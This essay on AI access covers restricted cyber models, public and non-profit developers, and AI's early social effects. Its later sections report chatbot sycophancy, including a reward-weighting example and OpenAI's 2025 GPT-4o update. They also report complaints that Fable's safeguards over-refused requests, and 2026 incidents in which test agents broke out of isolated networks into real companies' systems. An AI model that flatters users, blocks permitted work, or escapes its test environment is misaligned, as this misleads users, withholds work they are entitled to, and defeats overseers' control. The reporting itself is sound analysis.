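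OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to "a small group of alpha testers". It did not name them or explain how it chose them. Approved defenders would get access later through Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work. In a separate cybersecurity plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and restricting such capabilities to a few selected organisations. It evidently saw the small group as a temporary step.

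Daybreak has two tiers, and OpenAI decides who joins each. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal declarations among the conditions. The Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, while Red offers specialised models to people who carry out authorised attacks. On an OpenAI test of advanced requests, the specialised model of the time completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% in the Blue tier and 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards, so a defender who qualified only for Blue gained almost nothing on these tasks.

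On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Red customers. All approved Red customers were to get it over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

### Sorting out the motives

Both companies say they restrict access to prevent harm, but several other motives could lead to the same decision.

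| Possible motive | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Limits cover only dangerous tasks and loosen as safeguards improve |
| Limiting liability | Limits loosen when a law shields developers from lawsuits, though the danger is unchanged |
| Scarce computing | Limits cover all heavy use and loosen when new data centres open |
| Publicity | Independent testers find the model no more dangerous than those already on sale |
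| Favouring large customers | Big spenders get in before smaller organisations with more critical software |
| Government pressure | Access changes just after an official order or request |

A shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable and Mythos cost the same and should need about the same computing power for the same work, so steering a customer from Mythos to Fable saves very little of it. A shortage is a more plausible reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview in April, when the price was about three times as high. But a company short of computing power can reduce demand by raising its price, without vetting customers.

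Publicity is harder to rule out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post" and said people needed more transparency to substantiate Anthropic's claims. The objection was fair in April, when Anthropic had chosen nearly everyone who could test the model. Testers who depend on a developer for early access may also hesitate to publish unflattering results.

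Some evidence has since become public. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, according to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, and anyone can inspect Firefox's code. The patches suggest that Mythos was useful, but they do not establish that it was too far ahead of other models to release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline results in Anthropic's own report relied on internal tests or on settings unavailable to the public. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

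A warning can be true and still be good advertising, so it helps to look at whether the restrictions have hurt the company. Many Fable users complained that the safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic says that keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse has hurt its relationships with them. A company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to keep annoying its customers after the news coverage faded. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but a company that had given in to complaints might say the same. Independent attempts to get past both versions' safeguards would help show whether the new ones are as robust as Anthropic says.

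Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were launch partners, and all have invested in Anthropic. So much of the world depends on their software and equipment that they would belong on any sensible list, even though choosing them looks like favouritism. In August, Anthropic let businesses on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5 without joining the verification programme. This is better evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer because users receive only results, such as a suggested fix, and cannot steer the model towards an attack. The same argument would apply to a freelancer on a cheap plan. The product was still in testing, so Anthropic may extend it later, but safety alone doesn't explain why large customers came first.

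The government clearly caused the shutdown in June by issuing an order. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. But the order can't explain the original restriction in April.

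Liability is the hardest motive to test because a company afraid of lawsuits and one afraid of causing harm would both check users' identities and impose strict terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Overall, preventing harm best explains which tasks the companies restrict, while commercial interests and government pressure help explain who first gets access despite the restrictions.

### A head start measured in months

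Early access is most useful to organisations that can repair their software before attackers have a similar model. Open models trail the leading ones by roughly six months in cyber skills. Suppose an open equivalent of Mythos Preview appeared on 7 October, six months after the original, and an organisation needs three months to find and fix its worst flaws. A launch partner that started in April would finish three months before the open model arrived, and an organisation that joined in June would finish about a month before. One that first got access in October would finish three months after it arrived.

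Anthropic was less pessimistic, and in June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. On that schedule, the organisation that joined in October could finish between one month too late and five months early.

The first partners share some of this advantage with everyone else. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, anyone who updates the browser is safer, including people in poor countries. But a hospital that runs its own custom software gains nothing until someone examines that software. Organisations that are slow to install updates may even be worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

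Small organisations also find it harder to qualify for the most useful tiers. Anyone with a paid Claude plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access requires company-controlled devices and background checks, and a company testing its own systems also needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate. These precautions are sensible, but a large bank probably meets them already, while a small water company may not. Two large companies, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, were among the early users of both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber.

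Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, argue that workers and watchdogs should have been included too. Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open models, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

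Subsidies may narrow the gap. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. But credits don't help an organisation that fails the vetting or lacks staff to make the repairs.

The advantage also depends on nationality. All 11 named launch partners are based in the United States, and Anthropic did not say which countries it added in June. Organisations in countries that neither company serves have to wait for open models. Even close allies of the United States cannot count on access. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos under the June order, but it was again testing Anthropic's newest model before that model's release in November.

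### Would a public developer have been more open?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 while it was still a non-profit with no subsidiary that could pay out profits, so a developer doesn't need shareholders to choose a restricted release. How a public developer would have handled Mythos depends largely on the developer's purpose.

A national security laboratory would probably have restricted Mythos Preview more than Anthropic did. The government's order in June was stricter than Anthropic's own policy, and it excluded people by nationality, whatever they used the model for. Mythos Preview's users had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, and a government that owned the model might have kept some of them secret, because intelligence agencies can use unrepaired flaws for spying. The order is imperfect evidence, though, because a government loses no customers when it shuts down someone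 else's product and might be more reluctant to shut down its own.

A university or civilian research laboratory might have started with wider access, since its researchers build their careers on publishing. It could also have put hospitals and water companies ahead of technology firms. But it would have needed money to vet thousands of applicants and had less reason to build something like Fable. Anthropic could not sell Mythos as it was to most of its customers, so it had a strong commercial incentive to develop safeguards that would allow a general release. The same incentive could also lead a company to relax those safeguards too soon.

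A government could also influence access without building a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access for criticising the developer. At present OpenAI and Anthropic mostly choose their own users, and the US government, which has its own security interests, influences those choices more than any other outside body.

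## Could non-profit or public developers spread AI more widely?

Non-profits, universities and governments have already built language models and given them away, often with the training data and code that companies keep private. These models have cost very little by the industry's standards, but few people use them, and running a model for millions of people is much harder than publishing it.

### Models that anyone can inspect

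| Project | Who paid | Computing for training | What the developers published | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Mostly French public bodies | About 1.1 million chip-hours | Weights, code and part of the data, under a licence that bans some uses | 46 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2, a non-profit | About 1.4 million | Weights, code and data | Mainly English |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | About 6 million | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the data | 1,811 in training |
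| OpenEuroLLM (in progress) | Mostly the EU and its members | More than 10 million granted | Small test models so far | European languages |

A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and newer chips do more in that time.

More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the collaboration that built the language model BLOOM. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM's performance in English was fairly close to that of the original GPT-3, but by then OpenAI had newer versions that were better at following instructions.

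Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, trained its first OLMo model partly on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, according to *OLMo* (2024). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training a later model took 56 days on 1,024 chips and estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This figure excludes salaries and earlier research. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen originally funded Ai2, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it another $152 million.

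Ai2 claims in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that OLMo 2 could compete with Llama 3.1 and other open-weight models of similar size. But the largest OLMo has 32 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and took about 40% of the training text from languages other than English. The training data included 1,811 languages, but they tuned the model to converse in only 149. In their own tests, it was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tasks.

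Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on Apertus, estimate in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the model took 6 million chip-hours of computing. At Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $12 million. They warn that such figures often cover only the final training run.

Other European projects first built separate models for Swedish, Finnish, Italian and several more languages. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that this spread the available computing too thinly for anyone to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, is now pooling time on four large European supercomputers. Tan and colleagues, some of whom the project funds, say its models are still "unremarkable" next to the best open ones. Its 10 million chip-hours would be worth $20 million at $2 per hour. Anthropic spent that much on computing about every seven hours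 in the first nine months of 2026, though its total includes serving customers.

India has put public money into private developers as well as universities. In 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers. It later chose the company Sarvam AI to build a national model. Sarvam had already trained a small model for ten Indian languages, and AI4Bharat, a university research group, had built one for Hindi. These models compete with the cheap ChatGPT plan that OpenAI sells in India.

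A government can save most of the training cost by adapting a model that a company has published. Singapore's SEA-LION models serve speakers of Burmese, Khmer, Lao and other languages that many global models handle poorly. One version started from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama and, by Lu and colleagues' figures, took about 76,000 chip-hours of further training, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus took. Governments can keep saving this way only as long as companies keep publishing good models.

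### Why so few people use them

Swissinfo reports that people downloaded the Swiss AI model Apertus more than four million times in its first year, an average of about 330,000 a month. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads a month and the similar-sized Olmo 3-7B had 170,000.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A programmer's automated test may download the same model every night, while a hospital may download it once and serve thousands of people. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions. Nobody seems to have counted the people who use them. But ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so no plausible correction to the download counts would close the gap between Apertus and ChatGPT.

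This is partly because the models are weaker. Soon after Apertus launched, some users called it "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. It could not process images until version 1.5 came out in July 2026, nearly three years after ChatGPT gained that ability. The next major version is due in 2027, while companies often replace their models within months.

But quality can't easily explain why Llama 3.1-8B had 35 times as many downloads as Olmo 3-7B. If Ai2's tests are right, even the previous OLMo could compete with Llama models of its size. Llama 3.1 had been out for 18 months and Olmo 3 for only two. Many programmers had already built tools around Llama and had little reason to switch.

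The lack of a finished product matters too. When Apertus came out, experts could set it up easily, but practical use still required servers, cloud computing or a suitable interface, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*. Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, gave its business customers access to the model. Lavrovsky says the team never meant Apertus to rival ChatGPT, and sees it as a foundation for other people's products.

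LAION, a German non-profit, did not need a chatbot or an advertising campaign to spread its models, because programmers build them into other software. It used public supercomputers to train these models, which connect text with images or sounds. One of its sound models had 14 million downloads in a month, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1-8B. Tan and colleagues say that such models matched or beat similar closed ones when they came out.

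Too little marketing is the least convincing explanation for Apertus's limited use, at least in Switzerland, where its launch got plenty of publicity. More advertising might have persuaded more people to try it, but they would have found it weaker than the free chatbots they already had.

Apertus has done better where its unusual features matter. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of official documents to Apertus, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. Lu and colleagues warn governments against competing in fields that a few companies dominate, including translation. Ticino's move partly contradicts this advice, since a public model can apparently win customers even in such a field if they care enough about confidentiality.

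### Who pays for the answers?

Tan and colleagues argue that open models cannot give the public access to AI unless public institutions also pay to run them. They compare open weights to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. They think governments should fund the computers, apps and staff that turn a published model into a service. Public operators could also share what they learn from users with other open developers, whereas private hosts usually keep that information.

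The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, already runs public models for free on a small scale, using donated computing in several countries. It is the main provider of one of them, Apertus. Donations may be enough for a modest service, but a popular one could quickly outgrow them.

Suppose a public service has 10 million daily users and pays $1 for every million tokens its model processes. If each person uses 5,000 tokens a day, the service costs about $18 million a year, somewhat more than the estimated computing cost of training Apertus. If people switch to a model that reasons at length and each use 200,000 tokens a day, the cost rises to $730 million a year, or $73 per person. That is less than a third of the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. A rich country could afford it, but governments in most low-income countries spend less than $73 per person a year on health care.

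These made-up figures support the claim that open weights are not enough, but they don't show that the provider has to be public. Companies already run open models at low prices, and ChatGPT's free version reaches far more people than any public AI service does. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can withdraw what they offer, as Alibaba did when it ended the free version of its Qwen programming tool in April 2026. Public AI is therefore easier to defend as insurance against such withdrawals, or as a way to serve people whom companies neglect, than as a faster way to reach everyone. Tan works for the Public AI Network, so he has a stake in the idea.

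A public service also doesn't have to run a publicly developed model. It could run one from DeepSeek or Z.ai, much as rural electricity cooperatives bought power from other suppliers, and offer better answers without paying for training. But if those companies stopped publishing their models, the service would slowly become obsolete, which is a good reason for governments to keep some ability to train models, even if they rarely need it.

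Another worry is that public bodies would run AI services slowly and badly. Tan and colleagues accept that this is a real danger, but point to the internet, the Hubble telescope and GPS as public successes. Three hand-picked successes don't show that public projects usually go well, and many government computer projects have failed. Tan and colleagues also suggest giving public money to existing non-profits, which would avoid some of the bureaucracy.

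### If a state built it first

As of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), no government was publicly known to run a frontier AI project, so the evidence about states as first developers is indirect. GPS may be the most helpful example. The US military built it and, until 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. Since then, anyone in the world with a receiver has been able to use the accurate signal for free.

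A state might treat transformative AI in the same way, keeping the best version for its armed forces and giving everyone else a weaker one. But an extra GPS user costs the US government nothing, whereas an extra AI user needs computing power that the military might want for itself, so even a government willing to share AI widely could give civilians lower priority.

In a democracy, voters could demand universal service, and the legislature could require a public developer to serve every household, school and clinic at the same price, including those that would never be profitable to serve. But foreigners would have no vote. The US government's order in June 2026, which cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, suggests that it might also restrict their access if it owned the models.

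Secrecy could also weaken voters' influence. Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. A secret AI project might be just as hard for a legislature to supervise, and citizens who didn't know about it couldn't ask for access.

An authoritarian government might spread AI widely at home too, since AI could make the economy more productive and surveillance cheaper, but people there may be more limited in what they can do with it. Lu and colleagues count it as an advantage that a government with its own model can decide how the model handles history and national identity. In a democracy, journalists and courts can challenge those decisions, but without such checks, a government might give everyone an excellent AI tutor that won't answer questions about a massacre.

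Authoritarian states sometimes share their technology. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy where political parties are illegal, funds the institute that develops the Falcon models and publishes their weights. It may want prestige and influence abroad, and it gives up little by sharing a model that is well behind the frontier. China's best-known open models come from companies, so they are weaker evidence of how its government would treat a model of its own. A state's type of government is probably a better predictor of whether people can resist misuse of AI than of how many people will have it.

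### Manhattan, CERN, Intelsat or the stock market

A project owned by several countries would have to satisfy more than one electorate, but those countries would take longer to agree on decisions. The main proposals for national and international projects, and several for sharing the benefits of AI built by others, compare roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Speed | Who gets access | Who has control |
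|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | Fast, if well funded | The host government first | One government |
| CERN-style project | Slow to set up | Member countries, and everyone if it publishes | Member governments |
| Intelsat-style project | Faster if a few countries start it | Member countries, as customers | Governments, roughly by investment |
| Open global investment | Fast, since the companies exist | Customers, within the host's export laws | Shareholders and the host government |
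| Frontier AI Collaborative | Fast if it buys existing models | Countries that companies serve badly | Governments and their partners |
| Sharing resources | Slow | Developers in poorer countries | Mostly the recipients |
| Sharing access | Fast | People with devices and internet | Mostly the original developer |
| Sharing money | Depends on donors | Anyone, if they spend it on AI | Donors or recipients |
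| Windfall clause | Only after extreme profits | Nobody directly | The company, then whoever distributes the money |

Bostrom objects that a Manhattan-style project in the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence. Supporters could reply that this arrangement would protect a dangerous model better than any other, and that the government could share safer versions later. But rival states would have to trust that promise, and they might speed up their own projects instead, as the race models suggest.

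A project modelled on CERN, which gave away the Web, would be fairer and might be more acceptable to other powers. Its main difficulty is security, because staff from many countries would have access to the model before anyone had made it safe. Bostrom doubts that the project could prevent theft or keep up with companies. Limiting it to allies would reduce the security risk but exclude more people. Falling behind companies matters less if the aim is to spread AI rather than to build it first. A laboratory that published good models a year behind the frontier could still be useful to most of the world.

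Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network, was more like a business. Countries invested money, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated at first but gradually lost that position. Intelsat's treaty required it to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, so a poor country with little traffic didn't pay more than a rich one.

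An AI version of Intelsat could copy that rule, but votes based on investment would again favour rich countries. Intelsat partly dealt with this through a second body in which each country had one vote. Intelsat did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network. An AI version would not stop rival projects either without a separate agreement.

Bostrom prefers what he calls open global investment. Companies would develop AI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Governments would promise not to seize the companies. The companies might also place some data centres abroad to make it harder for their home government to break that promise. He thinks foreign investors would have less reason to race against a project they partly owned. Anthropic's stock market listing moved the world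 slightly closer to this model, although its public investors have little power.

Open investment would distribute ownership less unequally than a national project owned equally by Americans, even though poor people own hardly any shares. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and almost 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. It would be about 0.96 for the national project if everyone outside America owned nothing. The poorest half of the world would own almost nothing in either case, and Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

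Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product either. A government could ban exports to a country whose citizens had helped fund the model. Bostrom concedes this but replies that those citizens would at least receive some of the profits, which a Manhattan-style project would not give them. His proposal would therefore do more to spread profits among people with money to invest than to spread access to AI.

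Under the proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, governments and companies would jointly buy or build advanced models, adapt them to local languages and needs, and offer them at fair prices to people whom the market serves badly. The idea draws on bodies such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. AI models are harder to put to use than vaccines, however, because they need electricity, internet connections and people who know what to do with them. The proposal would therefore have the organisation pay for training and infrastructure and work with local businesses. That would make it much more expensive, and it could still spread dangerous abilities unless it kept control of the most capable models.

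### Sharing what someone else has built

Private inventors developed both the forceps used in difficult births and the three-point seat belt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, recount that the Chamberlen family, who invented the forceps in the early 1600s, kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business. Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, let its competitors use the seat belt for free in 1959. The two cases suggest that changing what private owners share can matter as much as moving ownership to a non-profit or public body.

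Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the chance to buy it, but they don't offer a detailed plan for achieving this. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three practical ways to share the benefits: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished models, and the money made from AI.

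Resources such as computing power, data and training for engineers let people build what they need instead of relying on what a foreign company sells. But each resource is of limited use without the others. A country that receives chips may have nobody to program them, and only about a fifth of AI researchers who trained in India were working there in 2022. Donors could offer computing and jobs together, or share cloud computing, which they can increase or withdraw as needs change. Being able to withdraw it also lets donors put pressure on the recipient.

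Sharing access is quicker because the models already exist. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unnecessary if companies spread AI widely anyway. In early 2025 they thought companies were unlikely to cut prices much for poorer countries, but OpenAI launched its cheap Indian plan that August, which strengthens the objection. However, India is a huge market, and companies have less reason to offer low prices in a small, poor country. Discounts also don't help people who are offline. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet in 2023, so cheaper connections might spread AI there more than cheaper models would.

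Money is the most flexible option because people can spend it on food or schools if they need those more than AI. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see an advantage in sharing technology, since foreign aid often comes with conditions that distort how people use it. Getting anyone to pay may be the greater difficulty. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A public fund that bought shares in AI companies early would depend less on yearly contributions, because its income would rise with the companies' profits.

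Under the windfall clause, proposed in 2019, a company would commit to giving away part of its profits above some extreme level, while that promise still costs it nothing. Suppose it promised 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, or above $1.2 trillion if world output is $120 trillion. It would then owe $160 billion on a profit of $2 trillion, which is about $20 for every person on Earth. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, even though that would be more than any company in history has made.

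Such a promise neither slows a company nor helps anyone use AI in the meantime. A company that powerful might also refuse to pay, or change the terms beforehand, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' profits. Dennis and colleagues suggest making the promise legally binding from the start, before the company's shareholders have much to lose. It would then work only if courts and governments could still enforce a contract against a company whose profits were larger than most countries' economies.

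## Do AI's early social effects depend on who developed it?

Wider access to AI can harm its users and other people. A chatbot may flatter its users, an employer may hire fewer beginners, an AI agent may break into a stranger's computer, and most of the profits may go to people who were already rich. A non-profit or government developer might have prevented some of these harms but not others.

### Answers that people like too much

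A chatbot first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Its developer then scores its answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users liked it.

People often like being agreed with, so the balance between these scores matters. Suppose the total score is

score = q + k × a

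Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's answers by q + ka, where q is the answer's quality, a is the share of users who give it a thumbs-up, and k is the weight the developer puts on their approval. Users ask about putting all their savings into a shaky business. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of them, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and gets a thumbs-up from 80%. The flattering answer scores higher if k is above 0.5. A developer that gives approval slightly too much weight can therefore end up with a flattering chatbot without wanting one.

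OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together, the changes probably weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy, as researchers call such flattery.

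Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks did not specifically test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after it had reached all users.

The profit motive may have had little to do with this. A non-profit still controlled OpenAI at the time, and a public laboratory that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could have made the same mistake. The quick withdrawal suggests that companies have good reason to remove flattery when it is obvious enough to embarrass them. Subtler flattery is more worrying because users may enjoy it without noticing it.

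Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues tested 11 models from seven companies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer that tracks repeat use could mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

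These results fit poorly with the theory of contract failure, which assumes that customers want the quality they can't check. If users prefer the worse answer, a non-profit that won't flatter them may lose them to a company that will.

All 11 models came from companies, so Cheng's results can't show whether non-profits' models flatter people less. They might not, because smaller developers often use larger developers' models in training. Ai2, for example, used GPT-4o's ratings of answers to train OLMo 2, which could have picked up some of GPT-4o's preferences.

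Models from the same company can also differ. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported some sycophancy in all of them except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI built o3 and GPT-4o under the same legal structure, so the difference in sycophancy must have come from how it designed and trained them.

Some families say chatbots have done much worse than flatter people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November.

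If the Raines prove their claim about testing, that would be evidence that competition contributed to the harm, as the race models predict. It would be weaker evidence about the effect of legal form, because families have made similar allegations against Character.AI, a conventional company. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, though a settlement doesn't establish who was right.

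Advertising could make dependence on AI more profitable. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates that self-control problems cause about 31% of social media use. An AI company that shows adverts would earn money from similar extra use, whereas one that charges a fixed monthly fee would pay for more computing without earning more. The subscription company still wants customers to renew, so it has some reason to flatter them, but less reason to prolong their conversations.

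When OpenAI announced its adverts, it said it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see the scores OpenAI uses in training. Anthropic isn't a non-profit, yet it refused adverts, so here too a developer's source of income seems to matter more than its legal form, though what it chooses to measure may matter more than either.

### Fewer openings for young workers

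The clearest early sign of harm to workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, that gap was 15%.

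Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses, and no comparable gap for experienced workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and they did not noticeably change base pay. One possible reason for the difference between young and experienced workers is that language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

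The three economists present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Other economists have several rival explanations:

- **Interest rates.** Higher rates discourage hiring, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them. But rates peaked long ago and the gap has kept widening.
- **Remote work.** The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. The gap in the payroll data persists, however, after adjusting for remote work.
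- **A weak market for all young people.** Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

The payroll data also have weaknesses. The gap is larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys, and controlling for education shrinks it. The effect of education could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it does the work they trained for.

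Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the best evidence that AI is involved, because interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

Even if AI explained all of it, the developer's form might not matter much, because employers decide whom to hire. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish workers found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations it covered, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Danish firms could buy the same products as American ones, so the products alone can't have determined what happened to jobs, at least before capable agents arrived.

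A developer can still influence employers through its prices, and a generous one might displace more workers. Suppose a junior employee costs an employer $3 per customer query, and an AI system costs its developer $1 per query to run. If the developer is a company that charges $3.50 per query, the employer keeps the employee. If it is a non-profit that charges $1, the employer saves $2 per query by replacing the employee. The saving might let the employer cut its prices, win more customers and hire people for other work, but it might not hire the same people.

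Product design could matter more than price, since AI is often already much cheaper than a worker. A developer can build a tool that finishes a task or one that teaches a beginner to do it. A public laboratory told to protect employment might prefer the teaching tool, but employers could buy the tool that finishes the task from someone else. A government that wants firms to train young people could subsidise apprenticeships without building any AI.

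### When test agents reached real systems

Developers often have a model attack a fictional company inside a test network to check whether it could help a hacker. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went beyond such tests and entered the systems of real organisations.

| Developer | Form | Cause the developer gave | When it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
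| OpenAI, own test | Public benefit corporation | Models broke out of an isolated network | By 21 July | 21 July, five days after the victim did |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Contractor's test was online by mistake | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, contractor's test | Public benefit corporation | Contractor's test was online by mistake | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Conventional company | Contractor's test was online by mistake | Late July | About 5 August, when the press reported it |
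| Google | Conventional company | Contractor's test was online by mistake | Late July | 18 September, after a press report |

In the first case, agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The other four involved Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, so the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) gave much the same explanation for its case.

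Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures after Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue, and argues that this issue reveals little about any particular model. Irregular made the mistake, so it has an interest in making the problem look small. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three. Still, Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reasonably sees mostly a failure to manage a supplier. Incidents at four companies that shared a faulty supplier are much weaker evidence than four independent accidents would be.

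The Hugging Face incident was different because, as ComplexDiscovery stresses, OpenAI ran that test itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. That reflects badly on OpenAI, but we cannot tell from one company's failure whether public benefit corporations in general are more careless.

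The disclosure dates look more informative, though chance could easily explain the pattern. The two public benefit corporations announced their Irregular cases within about a week of learning of them, while the two conventional companies confirmed theirs only when journalists had the story. We would expect this if a mission made companies more candid, but a random order of disclosure would also put the two public benefit corporations first one time in six.

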